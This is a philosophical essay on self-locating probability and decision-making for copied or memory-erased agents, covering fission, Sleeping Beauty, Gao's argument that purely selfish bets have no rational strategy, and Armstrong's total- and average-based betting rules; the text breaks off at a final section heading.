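# Can "maximise my own reward" guide a rational choice? First-person self-interest and group-averaged decision rules

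## Copies, lost memories and the question of whose reward counts

Philosophers and decision theorists study problems in which a person has to form a belief or place a bet without knowing which of several people she is. In some, a machine has copied her. In others, a drug has erased her memory of an earlier day, so she cannot tell whether it is that day or a later one. The traditional question is what she should believe, but more recent work also asks what she should do. The answer to that depends heavily on whom she wants to benefit, because the others in her position may want something different.

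### Fission

While a woman sleeps, an alien surgeon splits her body down the middle and completes each half by cloning the missing side. In the morning two people wake. Both remember going to bed as the same woman, and no human test could tell them apart. L has the original left half, and R has the original right half. Each knows what the surgeon did, but not whether she is L or R.

The surgeon's procedure involves no chance, and an onlooker who watched the whole night would have no uncertainty left. If the onlooker picked one of the two women at random, the probability of picking L would be 1/2. But the woman who has just woken is asking about herself, and she refers to herself as "I", without using a description or a random draw.

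### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga gave the Sleeping Beauty problem its standard form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, had already given it its name. In the problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

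Halfers answer 1/2, arguing that waking teaches Beauty nothing about the coin because she already knew on Sunday that it was fair and that she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, with fifty heads and fifty tails, Beauty would wake fifty times after heads and a hundred times after tails, so a third of her wakings would follow heads.

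Elga sides with the thirders, but his main argument doesn't rely on counting. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. Today would then be Monday or Tuesday, and she should think them equally likely, because the two days would feel the same and the same facts about the world would hold on either. Now suppose she learned instead that today is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and she should give a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. Monday with heads is therefore as likely as Monday with tails, which is as likely as Tuesday with tails. The three probabilities add up to one, so each is 1/3.

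The problem also has a copying version, known as the incubator, in which there is no Beauty on Sunday. A machine creates one Beauty after heads and two after tails, in separate, identical rooms. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) treats the two versions as variants of a single problem. Armstrong thinks the difference between them is how much the awakened Beauties care about one another.

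### Knowing every fact except who one is

A self-locating belief is about the believer's own place in the world, whereas an ordinary belief is about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the distinction with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He already believes that this shopper is making a mess, but he stops and rearranges the sack in his own cart only when he realises that he is the shopper. He has learned which shopper he is, and his beliefs about what the supermarket is like have not changed. Self-locating beliefs are usually compared to the "you are here" arrow on a map, because someone can draw the map perfectly and still not know where to put the arrow.

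David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If a god found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concluded that knowing who one is cannot be a matter of knowing one more proposition.

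The gods have the complete outside view, a description of the whole situation that names every person and moment but marks none of them as "I" or "now". L and R also have a complete outside view of the surgery. Each could write out the full history of the night and still not know whether they are L or R.

Xianda Gao (2018), in *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, draws a different conclusion from a case of this type. Someone wakes alone and reads on the wall that she is one of a trillion clones aliens have made of a certain human, and that all the rooms are identical. She knows which clone she is in the sense that she can point at herself, but she has no description that would let a stranger find her. Even if she holds up six fingers, some other clone may be doing the same. Gao takes the pointing to be basic. On his view, "I" is a primitive self, which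 a person knows directly from her own perspective and which no further fact explains or selects. His perspective-based reasoning forbids combining this "I" with the outside view in one argument.

A self-locating probability is the probability of an answer to a question such as "Am I L?" or "Is today Monday?" The person asking may already have a complete description of the world from the outside. Whether such probabilities exist is disputed.

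### Two rules for assigning the numbers

Under the self-sampling assumption, Beauty reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers in her reference class (the group she counts herself among) who actually exist, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who, for all she knows, might exist, which gives heads a probability of 1/3. Armstrong divides her belief among the possible awakenings under each assumption as follows.

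| Awakening | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both rules have awkward consequences. If Beauty follows self-sampling and then learns that today is Monday, ordinary updating raises her probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 (1/2 divided by 3/4), even though the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. Self-indication gives the more natural 1/2 once she learns it is Monday, but only because she lowered her probability from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking, when she seemed to have learned nothing.

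The gap widens with bigger numbers. Gao adapts an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a thousand numbered rooms each hold one clone if a coin lands heads, but only the first ten do if it lands tails. A clone who uses self-sampling starts at 50 per cent for heads and becomes about 99 per cent sure of tails when she learns she is in room 7. A clone who uses self-indication starts about 99 per cent sure of heads and drops to 50 per cent when she learns her room number.

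Both rules rest on a random-sample assumption, that one may reason as if "I" had been randomly drawn from a group of observers. Gao rejects it because no such draw took place, but he is still a halfer, so one can be a halfer without accepting the self-sampling assumption. He gives heads a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes and still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, a combination known as double halving. He also holds that "the probability that today is Monday" has no valid meaning for her.

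### Ranking acts

Decision theorists commonly rank acts by expected utility. To find it, one takes each outcome an act might have, multiplies the value of that outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She values staying dry while carrying the umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so she should take it. These values measure her preferences, which the theory doesn't require to be selfish.

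The formula does not specify what "given A" means when other people are choosing too. Under causal evaluation, a person judges an act only by its effects, holding other people's choices fixed. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes a voter who would lose a couple of hours' work by going to the polls, in a state where her candidate has well over a 99 per cent chance of winning. Her ballot can change the result only if the other votes are evenly split or her candidate trails by one. The trip therefore looks hard to justify by its effect on the result, although the candidate would lose if all the candidate's supporters stayed at home.

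A linked choice is one that a person evaluates assuming that everyone in the same situation will choose the same way. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) illustrates this assumption with two pupils in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither influences the other. If one pupil knows her answer is right, she may assume that any competent pupil got the same one.

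Hofstadter tested the idea with twenty friends in a game for real money. Each was to send him a C or a D, which he would score against the other nineteen letters. If all sent C, each would receive $57, and if all sent D, each would receive $19. But whatever the others sent, a friend would get at least $19 more by sending D than by sending C. One friend, Sidney Nagel, evaluated his choice causally, treating the other letters as already fixed, and chose D with regret. Hofstadter thought that perfectly rational players would all reach the same answer, leaving only two possible outcomes, and that each should therefore send C. His friends' answers did not support the premise that they would all agree. Of the first seven he reports, five chose D and two chose C.

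The premise is far safer for exact copies. If two Beauties have the same mind and face the same offer, one cannot accept while the other refuses. Armstrong calls this kind of restriction on possible joint decisions a linking. A causal theorist can grant that the copies will match and still deny that the match matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the case with two isolated players who think exactly alike. One player's choice is good evidence of the other's but has no effect on it, and only effects count on the causal view.

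### Three goals

Someone with a first-person objective wants to maximise the reward of the one person she picks out as "I", and gives no weight to her copies' rewards. Someone with an aggregate objective wants to maximise the total or average reward of all the copies or awakenings. Armstrong asks whether the Monday Beauty would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty could have three. If only her own reward counts, she loses a chocolate and gains nothing. The trade raises the total over both awakenings from one chocolate to three, and the average from a half to one and a half.

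Maximising the total and maximising the average always lead to the same choice in the fission case, because there are two people whatever happens and the average is half the total. They can lead to different choices when the number of people varies. Suppose Beauty gains £1 at every awakening. After heads, the total and the average are both £1. After tails, the total is £2 but the average is still £1, so a person who cares about the total gives the tails case twice the weight. Armstrong uses this difference to derive thirder-like bets for people who care about the total and halfer-like bets for people who care about the average.

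Two identical copies can share the first-person objective "everything to me" and still disagree about which outcome is better, as Armstrong observes. Similarly, two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" may end up on opposite sides of a war. Gao traces self-interest to the first-person perspective itself. My pain matters most to me because I am the one who feels it, but from the outside, a difference in room numbers is no reason to favour one clone over another.

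Now suppose L and R each face two buttons. The left button pays £10 to the person who presses it if she is L, and nothing otherwise. The right button pays her £6 if she is R, and nothing otherwise. If their choices are linked, L does better when both press left and R does better when both press right. The pair should press left, since £10 in total is more than £6, and they don't need to know who is who. But if each considers only her own reward, her choice depends on her probability p of being L. The left button is worth £10p to her on average and the right button £6(1 − p), so she should press left when p is above 3/8. The random-sample assumption would make p equal to 1/2, so she should press left, but without that assumption or a replacement she has no value for p.

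Suppose I am one of the two copies. I know everything the surgeon did, and I know that what is good for one of us is bad for the other. Pressing left would be best for the pair, but I care only about my own reward. Is there anything I ought to do? Gao holds that no strategy is rational for this goal. His critics reply that the goal is either determinate after all or needs restating.

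## The argument that no strategy maximises my own reward

Gao makes his case partly in the 2018 paper and partly in posts on LessWrong, an online forum, where he writes as dadadarren. One post, *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, has nearly the same title as the paper and links to a PDF of "my complete argument". He says the PDF covers repeated experiments and bets in its third section, disagreements between perspectives in its fourth and invalid probabilities in its fifth, which matches the paper. The paper contains the account of the self and of probability, but the claim about strategies comes mostly from the posts.

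### From the primitive self to the missing strategy

Suppose I wake after the alien surgery as either L or R, and somebody offers me a bet on which one I am. Gao's reasoning has five steps.

1. "I" is primitive. I pick myself out directly, without using a description.
2. Nothing determines which of the two copies is me.
3. So "I am L" has no probability.
4. To rank bets on being L by what they bring to me alone, I need that probability.
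5. So if my own reward is all I care about, no strategy for such bets is rational.

The first step rests on how people identify themselves. In *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021), Gao compares the copies to identical twins. Other people need some visible difference to tell the twins apart, but each twin can tell himself from his brother without knowing of one. Gao adds that I can imagine being taller, or of the other sex, or born at a different time, and it would still be me as long as I experienced the world from that body. He infers that "I" doesn't stand for a list of features, so another person could share all of mine and I would still not confuse the two of us.

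Gao illustrates the second step with coloured paper. Experimenters clone a sleeping man, choose one of the resulting pair at random, and put red paper in his room and blue paper in the other's. Before the man opens his eyes, the probability that he will see red is 1/2 because the experimenters assigned the colours at random, but no random process determined whether he would be the original or the clone. Gao makes the same distinction between people created in numbered rooms and people assigned to them by lot. An imagined lottery in which each soul drew a body before waking would bring back the original difficulty, because someone would have to say which soul "I" refers to.

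Gao accepts that "I am L" is either true or false. One critic pointed out that I could ask the scientist who made the copies, since he knows which is which, and argued that until he replied I should be 50 per cent confident of each answer. Gao agrees that the scientist could tell me, but he denies that every fact has a probability. If asked how confident he was, he would say "I don't know". He thinks the question makes no sense from either the outside view or my own perspective, because it needs both at once. From the outside view there are two copies to divide the probability between, but nothing marks either as me. From my own perspective I know exactly whom I mean, but the other copy is just part of my surroundings, so I can't treat the two of us as interchangeable cases.

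An obvious reply is that the answer is 1/2 whichever copy "I" refers to, so it doesn't matter which. Gao responds that a question has to be complete before anyone can solve it. People who give 1/2 to "I am the original" also give 1/2 to "my counterpart is the original", yet still regard these as different questions.

He also argues that I can assign a probability to being the original only by adding an assumption, and that the usual assumptions can give very different probabilities. Suppose the scientist's machine works only 1 per cent of the time, but makes a million clones when it does. Under self-sampling, the probability that I am the original is just over 99 per cent. Under self-indication, which gives more weight to outcomes with more people in them, it is about 1 in 10,000. A ticket that pays me $1 if I am the original is therefore worth either 99 cents or a hundredth of a cent. Gao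 also mentions Elga's "brain race", in which an enemy makes hundreds of copies of a man and threatens to torture them unless he obeys. The man should think he is probably one of the copies, so he has reason to give in. But he could respond by making thousands more copies, whom he will torture if they do obey, and the enemy could then make more still.

Both assumptions give 1/2 in the fission case, so their disagreement in other cases doesn't show that 1/2 is wrong for L and R. The weakest point in the argument is the step from "nothing determines which copy is me" to "there is no probability that I am L". Many people think a probability summarises what someone knows. They can give "I am L" a probability of 1/2 because they have no more reason to believe it than to doubt it, whether or not any lottery took place. Several of Gao's critics hold this view. He replies that the principle of indifference,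 which tells people to treat possibilities as equally likely when they can't tell them apart, often leads to paradoxes. Those paradoxes are a reason to be careful with the principle, but they don't show that it fails for two symmetrical copies.

The fourth step connects probability to choice. In *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* (2023), where CDT stands for causal decision theory, Gao argues that a probability about "I" should guide decisions about my own reward. Defenders of such probabilities usually show instead that a group would do better if every member relied on them. Gao takes this as a sign that these probabilities fail to guide the decisions they should suit best. The step is open to dispute because some rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, rank options without using probabilities.

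### The $1000 and $999 games

A critic tested Gao's view with two games. In both, you are paid only if your answer is right. In the first, the surgeon has split you once, and you can say "I am L" for $1000 or "I am not L" for $999. In the second, the surgeon has split you twice, so there are four of you, called LL, LR, RL and RR. You can say "I am LR" for $1000 or "I am not LR" for $999.

The critic works out the expected values in the middle column below, and so would claim to be L after one split but deny being LR after two. The last column shows the copies' combined winnings if they all give the same answer.

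| Statement | Expected value | Total for all copies |
|---|---|---|
| "I am L" | 0.5 × $1000 = $500 | $1000 |
| "I am not L" | 0.5 × $999 = $499.50 | $999 |
| "I am LR" | 0.25 × $1000 = $250 | $1000 |
| "I am not LR" | 0.75 × $999 = $749.25 | $2997 |

The critic calls 0.5 and 0.25 probabilities but doesn't insist on that word. If Gao would make the same moves as the critic, based on the same arithmetic, they disagree only about definitions.

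Gao accepts the arithmetic as a description of the group. Dividing each total by the number of copies gives exactly the critic's expected values, because the decimals are the fractions of the copies who would be right. But if I say "I am L", I will get either $1000 or nothing, and Gao sees no reason why I should use a fraction of the group to judge which answer is better for me. I could use it that way if I were a random sample of the copies, but he rejects that assumption.

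The group calculation also depends on the four copies choosing alike, since they collect $2997 only if all of them say "I am not LR". Gao points out that my answer affects my own reward but not what the others say or receive. So someone who defends the critic's moves by citing the totals has changed the goal and stopped judging the act by its effects. The critic's own calculation avoids this because it is about one person's expected winnings and doesn't require the others to do anything. But it requires my probability of being LR to be 0.25, which Gao denies.

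Gao holds that either guess is as good as the other. If he were playing, he would always give the positive answer because it takes less effort, so he would say "I am L" in the first game and "I am LR" in the second. If all four copies did the same in the second game, three of them would leave with nothing and the total would fall from $2997 to $1000. Gao can accept this, because neither total measures what he himself would receive.

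The critic pressed Gao on this point, arguing that whatever the theory, Gao would still say something and think something first. If everyone, including Gao, would in fact make the critic's moves after doing something like the critic's arithmetic, then those moves would almost certainly be correct in some reasonable sense. A theory that denied this would either rely on unusual meanings of words or contain a mistake.

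This shows that Gao's player can't avoid acting, since he is certain to get nothing if he stays silent. But a person can be forced to choose without having a reason to choose one option over another, and Gao's answer to the second game, if he means it, is a counterexample to the assumption that everyone would make the same moves. Gao's explanation for why the critic's moves are so attractive is that people naturally care about others who resemble them, so they are happy to enrich their copies at the expense of whoever is offering the bet. When the selfish goal doesn't settle what to do, they can switch to this other goal without noticing. The critic conceded that this was a real danger and that the games were a less useful test than they had seemed, then turned to a variant in which a coin toss decides which payout machine each copy gets.

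More splits make Gao's position harder to accept. After ten splits there are 1024 copies, and only one has been L all ten times. Suppose I can bet that I am that copy or bet that I am not, for about the same prize. Gao has to say that I have no selfish reason to prefer the second bet, although it would win for 1023 of us. Many people will find it easier to reject one of his premises than to believe this, and they can reasonably count it against the premises. Gao would ask why the results for the other 1023 copies are evidence about mine.

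### Beauty's other appointment

A more practical version of the challenge involves memory loss. Dadadarren's *Sleeping Beauty Problem, Anthropic Principle and Perspective Reasoning* denies that Beauty has any probability for its being Monday. In reply, the statistician Radford Neal supposed that the researchers have promised Beauty $120 if she completes their experiment. She had already agreed to take part in another experiment on Monday afternoon, which pays $120 + X, but she forgot this and remembers only during one of her awakenings. If it is Monday and she leaves, she will earn the larger sum. If it is Tuesday, the other experimenters have already cancelled, and she will lose her $120 by leaving.

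A thirder gives Monday a probability of 2/3, so she should leave if 2/3 × (120 + X) is more than 120, which means X must be more than $60. A halfer who gives Monday a probability of 3/4 should leave if X is more than $40. Neal also worked out what Beauty would earn on average if she always left on remembering, assuming that she rarely remembers. She wakes on Monday whichever way the coin lands but on Tuesday only after tails, so on average she gains X twice for every time she loses $120. She therefore comes out ahead if 2X is more than 120, which again means X must be more than $60. Neal asked how Beauty is supposed to decide if the probability of Monday has no meaning.

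Neal's Beauty case is in one way harder for Gao than the fission games. L and R keep separate winnings, so anyone who adds them together is caring about two people. Beauty has one bank account, and the same woman collects the pay at the end whether she remembered on Monday or on Tuesday. It is therefore much less obvious that calculating her average earnings replaces her interests with a group's.

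Gao has grounds for setting the case aside, but they depend on his view of the self. He says that, from Beauty's own perspective, the person who wakes on the other day is not her, and he requires bets meant to reveal her probabilities to follow that perspective. Under this rule, a machine that copies someone must also copy her money or debts, and if a drug erases a day from her memory, the researchers must cancel that day's gains and losses. Neal's payments break the rule, but so would real wages, and a person who needs the money might wonder why she should accept it.

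### Splitting again and again

Gao denies that "I am L" has a probability, and he argues for this by imagining the surgery repeated. Whichever copy I am when I wake, I can go through it again the next night. Every morning I ask whether I am the one with yesterday's left half, and suppose I eventually learn the answers and count them. Gao holds that there is no reason for my share of L's to approach any particular value, however many times I repeat the surgery. Each operation produces one L and one R, but nothing decides which of them will be me. If an onlooker picked one of the two at random each morning, the share of L's among those picks would approach a half, but the picks would not be my own history.

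By contrast, if someone tosses a fair coin in front of me after every split, Gao expects me to see heads about half the time. Suppose that I turn out to be R every time, so that my share of L's is zero, or L every time, so that it is 100 per cent. In either case I should still see about as many heads as tails, because every coin I meet is fair. My share of L's, unlike the long-run share of heads I can expect, depends entirely on which line of descent is mine.

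Critics reply by counting the copies' histories. After n splits there are 2ⁿ copies, each with a different history, and n!/(k!(n − k)!) of those histories contain exactly k L's. After ten splits, 210 histories contain four L's, 252 contain five and 210 contain six, for a total of 672 out of 1024, or about 66 per cent. Only one history contains nothing but L's. As the number of splits grows, so does the share of histories in which close to half the results are L. After a hundred splits, about 96 per cent of the copies have been L between 40 and 60 times.

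One participant in the discussion of *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities* used a count of this kind to argue that every copy should stick to 50 per cent, even the one who has been L every time. That copy already knew how the surgery worked, so he has learned nothing from his unusual record about what it will do next. The next operation will again turn him into one L and one R. If he relies on his record and forecasts another L with a confidence of perhaps 10/11, his two successors will have an average squared error of about 0.42, compared with 0.25 if he had said 50 per cent.

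Gao replies that the critic has described the situation from the outside. The count shows that 672 of the 1024 copies have a balanced history. I can conclude that I probably have one only if I assume that I am a random or typical member of the 1024, and the count does not justify that assumption. Similarly, sticking to a forecast of 50 per cent reduces the average error of the two successors, but I will be only one of them.

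The critic then tried to remove the group by having the scientist kill one of the two copies at random after each split, leaving one survivor. The critic's answers stayed the same. Gao objected that the critic was still treating "I" as a random one of the two, but this variant is a harder problem for him than that objection suggests. After ten rounds, the one person left has one history, and an onlooker can work out from the random killings alone that it has a 66 per cent chance of containing four to six L's. The survivor knows that he is the person the onlooker is talking about. Gao would have to say that the onlooker has a probability for that history and the survivor has none. He accepts elsewhere that two people can share all their information and rightly disagree about a coin because one of them is thinking of himself as "I". In this case, though, it is hard to see why the survivor's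 perspective would undermine the onlooker's reasoning.

Another participant defended Gao by asking what you would say to an unlucky copy who has guessed L hundreds of times, has been R every time and has lost a lot of money. The critic who devised the $1000 and $999 games answered that the same question arises with ordinary coins. Suppose someone tosses a coin marked L and R, hides it in a box in front of you, and puts a coin with the opposite face up in a box in front of Bob. You each guess your own coin, for the same payouts as in the first game. You should clearly guess L, even though you could get a long run of R's, and one of you will lose in each round if you both guess L. The existence of an unlucky person therefore doesn't show that the strategy was wrong.

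Gao agrees that a long run of heads, which he calls a freakishly unlikely event, can spoil the payoff from a good strategy. But his answer doesn't depend on such bad luck. If I have been L in every one of a long series of splits, he thinks that is simply who I am, so he doesn't call it unlikely.

We can't decide between Gao and his critics from the numbers alone. If each copy watches a separate coin toss after every split, then on average 672 of the 1024 copies will have seen between four and six heads, and one will have seen ten. The figures for L's are the same. For Gao, the difference is that chance produced the heads but played no part in my being L.

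A further objection is that a probability can be 1/2 without a long-run frequency of 1/2. If you know that a coin is biased but not which way, it seems reasonable to give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, although you know that the share of heads will settle at some other value. Gao replied that the relevant series includes all tosses of coins with an unknown bias, and that half of those will be heads. The objector said that no such series was needed, because having no reason to favour either of two outcomes is enough to justify a probability of 1/2.

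This exchange weakens the repetition argument. Gao appeals to a class of similar coins to assess a single coin, which is very close to what he forbids when I appeal to a class of similar copies to assess my own case. He can defend the difference by saying that the coin, unlike me, is an ordinary member of its class. But then the argument depends on the premise that "I" is primitive, and someone who rejects that premise need not be persuaded by the repetitions.

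### What "no rational strategy" means

Gao words his conclusion in several ways, and they are not equivalent. There are at least four things he could mean.

| Reading | Meaning in the first game |
|---|---|
| No option is uniquely required | I am not obliged to say "I am L" rather than "I am not L" |
| Every option is permitted | I can say either without being irrational |
| The goal is ill-defined | "More money for me" has no clear meaning |
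| There is no standard of success | Nothing makes one way of guessing better for me than another |

In a comment, dadadarren writes that for a choice about his own benefit "there is no singular rational decision". This is his mildest wording, and taken by itself it means only that no option is uniquely required. In *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT*, he makes the stronger claim that there is "no rational strategy for this objective". His answer to the games, that either guess is fine and neither is more valid, suggests that every option is permitted.

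He considers the probability that I am L invalid, but he doesn't think the goal is ill-defined. In the mildly worded comment, he says it would be hard to dismiss maximising my own benefit as something no real person would do. He also thinks I know perfectly well who "I" is.

A single guess has a standard of success, because I either receive the money or I don't, but a strategy has none. Before I guess, I have no expected value with which to compare "I am L" and "I am not L", and if I repeat the game many times, Gao says there is no frequency that one policy could exploit better than another. This reading fits his texts best. It explains why he can say both that no strategy is rational and that either guess is fine. No reason favours either guess, so nobody can fault me for choosing one over the other.

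The claim that every option is permitted still needs a restriction. If I refuse to guess, I get nothing whichever copy I am, while either guess might win me something. Refusing is therefore a poor choice even for someone who does not assign any probability to being L. Gao's claim is plausible only for options like the two guesses, where one is better if I am L and the other is better if I am R.

Gao also cannot mean that the two guesses are equally valuable. If they were equally valuable at $999 each, raising the prize for "I am L" to $1000 would make that guess better, just as a small discount settles a choice between two identical coats. Gao denies that the extra dollar makes any difference, and his reasoning would be the same for an extra million. So when he says that one guess is as good as the other, he must mean that there is no ranking between them.

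### Where selfish choice still works

Gao allows that a person who has been through fission can still make some selfish choices, such as bets on coins. In the paper he says that a selfish Beauty should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, provided that each copy has her own account. In *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities* he describes a scientist who clones me only when a coin lands tails. After a hundred rounds, someone offers me a bet on each toss that costs $2 and pays $5 for heads. Gao would take every bet, because he gives heads a probability of 1/2 and expects $2.50 from each. Someone who used the thirder's 1/3 would expect only about $1.67 and should refuse. In his experience thirders usually find a reason to take the bets anyway, so an observer might see no difference in behaviour. He and his opponents differ most directly over bets on being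 the original, and he says that only the person betting can verify her own gain from those.

Selfish planning is also possible when an act affects all of a person's successors in the same way. If the woman can decide before the surgery whether both copies will wake in a warm room or a cold one, she doesn't need to know which copy she will be. In such cases, Gao advises doing whatever is best for the successors. He counts anyone who will remember having been her as her future self, and he thinks there is no further fact or probability about which of them will really be her.

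A participant in the discussion doubted that Gao could claim this. The participant argued that the woman takes the outside view if she counts everyone who will remember being her, but that if she refuses to take it, she has only the present moment and cannot plan. Gao agreed that nobody can directly identify a future self, because there is no experience of the future to rely on. But he thought this was a problem for selfish planning only when the successors' interests conflict.

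Even a very small conflict between the woman's successors, L and R, seems to be enough. Suppose that before the surgery someone offers her a deal that will give L a million pounds and cost R a penny. She has no probability of becoming either, so if she cares only about her own reward, Gao's view gives her no reason to accept. She would accept at once if she cared about their combined total.

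## Maximising the total or the average over all copies

Suppose a woman who has just woken from the alien surgery wants all the copies, taken together, to end up with as much money as possible, rather than to maximise her own winnings. She can pursue this goal from the outside view, without knowing which copy she is. She needs to know how many copies there are, what each would win under each policy, and how likely any coin is to land heads.

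Armstrong built his anthropic decision theory on this idea ("anthropic" here means "about one's own place among observers"). He works only from what halfers and thirders both accept, which is that the coin is fair, that identical copies will decide alike, and that Beauty has certain preferences. He does not say how confident she should be of heads when she wakes, partly because her probabilities wouldn't fix her choice anyway. Suppose someone offers her a bet on tails at every awakening. A thirder who evaluates causally and a halfer who treats her choice as linked will place the same bets, because both give tails twice the weight of heads. The thirder does so because she thinks tails is twice as likely, while the halfer thinks the two are equally likely but expects to make the bet twice after tails.

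In the $1000 and $999 games, the copies win the most in total if they all claim to be L after one split ($1000 against $999) and all deny being LR after two ($2997 against $1000). The same answers give the largest average, since the number of copies is fixed in each game. The critic makes the same choices, but here they don't depend on anyone's probability of being LR.

They do depend on counting the copies equally. Suppose only LR will go home to the woman's children, and before the surgery the woman decided that LR's winnings should matter as much as those of the other three combined. Half of $1000 is $500, and half of $999 is $499.50, so all four copies should now say "I am LR", although three of them will be wrong.

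Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, turns this into a general point. Let Wᵢ be the winnings of copy i and cᵢ the weight a person gives them. If she maximises

G = Σ cᵢWᵢ

she will bet exactly as if her probability of being copy i were cᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. With equal weights, four copies will each bet as if the probability of being LR were 0.25. Adlam concludes that in practice such numbers are a "caring measure", a term she takes from work by Hilary Greaves on quantum mechanics. They record how much a person values each copy's winnings. Ordinary probabilities are different. If I want to win money on a bent coin, I still have to find out how often it lands heads, but once I have decided how much each copy matters to me, there is nothing left to find out.

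Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert to show that copies who can't tell themselves apart don't have to aim at the plain total, even though none of them can favour herself. Experimenters make five copies of a woman, number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keep them in a coma for a year, feeding each in proportion to her number. They then wake the copies and ask each to bet on her own number. If the copies want as many of themselves as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. But if they think winnings matter more when they go to a heavier person, and the heaviest copy weighs more than the two lightest combined, they should all bet on 10.

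The second goal is peculiar but coherent, and Adlam's argument only requires it to be coherent. Her example would be cleaner if the experimenters hadn't handed out the numbers at random. Gao accepts probabilities that come from a real lottery, so he could say that each copy has a two-in-five chance of having drawn a 1 and has a selfish reason to bet on it.

### A coupon at every awakening

Maximising the total and maximising the average can lead to different choices when chance determines how many people there are. In Armstrong's example, Beauty can buy a coupon for £x each time she wakes, and each coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The seller is an unconscious machine, so no seller's gains or losses enter the calculation.

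Beauty works out on Sunday what she would like her later selves to do. If they buy and the coin lands heads, one Beauty loses x. If it lands tails, two Beauties each gain 1 − x. The expected total is

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. If she cares about the average instead, the tails outcome is worth 1 − x, however many Beauties share in it, and the expected value is

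½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

which is positive as long as x is below 1/2. At a price of 60p, a Beauty who cares about the total should buy, because she expects to gain 10p per experiment. A Beauty who cares about the average should refuse, because she expects to lose 10p.

These prices are also the probabilities that thirders and halfers give to tails, although both calculations use a probability of 1/2. The first calculation gives tails extra weight because tails pays out twice. If the machine sold only one coupon per experiment, however often Beauty woke, the break-even price would be 1/2 even for someone who cared about the total. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, a post that rejects the thirder's account, says that its author and thirders will agree on which bets to take under any payment scheme. It disputes the further claim that a participant has evidence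 that this particular coin landed tails.

Beauty can reach the price of 2/3 without caring about anyone's welfare. In the post *Anthropic decision theory I*, Armstrong (2011) describes a "selfless" agent who cares only about the state of the world and whose motto is "Save the rainforests". If two Beauties each win 40p for the rainforests, the rainforests get 80p, so a selfless Beauty will pay the same price as one who adds up the welfare of her copies.

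Armstrong uses the same arithmetic to explain a consequence of self-indication, Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and their theories favour neither. A philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary because his own existence makes it almost certain that he is in the larger universe, and he offers to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong supposes that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one a trillion trillion. If the philosopher wants to maximise their total winnings, these odds are reasonable even if he thinks the two universes equally likely, since a trillion trillion philosophers win the bet in the large universe. If he wants to maximise their average winnings, he should accept nothing worse than even odds.

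### Averaging over a larger population

The price of 1/2 assumes that Beauty averages over her awakenings and nobody else. Suppose she also cares about Ω other people, who exist however the coin lands and don't buy coupons. After heads, the population is 1 + Ω, and the average changes by −x/(1 + Ω). After tails, the population is 2 + Ω, and the average changes by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω). Heads and tails are equally likely, so she breaks even when

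2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) = x/(1 + Ω)

Multiplying out gives 2(1 + Ω) = x(4 + 3Ω), and therefore

x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

| Other people (Ω) | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.500 |
| 1 | £0.571 |
| 2 | £0.600 |
| 10 | £0.647 |
| 100 | £0.664 |

As the population grows, the price rises towards 2/3. One more person then hardly changes the number by which Beauty divides, so maximising the average becomes nearly the same as maximising the total.

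Armstrong compares this with the well-known difficulty that self-sampling probabilities depend on whom one counts in the reference class. If Beauty treats herself as a random member of a class that includes the Ω others, and then notices that she is one of the Beauties, self-sampling gives tails a probability of 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is exactly the break-even price.

Self-sampling and averaging both give answers that depend on whether my neighbours are included. This is awkward for both views, but more so for self-sampling, because it is stranger for the probability that a coin landed tails to depend on whether I count my neighbours as observers like me than for my choices to depend on whether I care about them. Still, my neighbours neither buy coupons nor receive anything from them, and many people would consider it a defect of averaging that they affect the price at all.

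### Keeping to Sunday's plan

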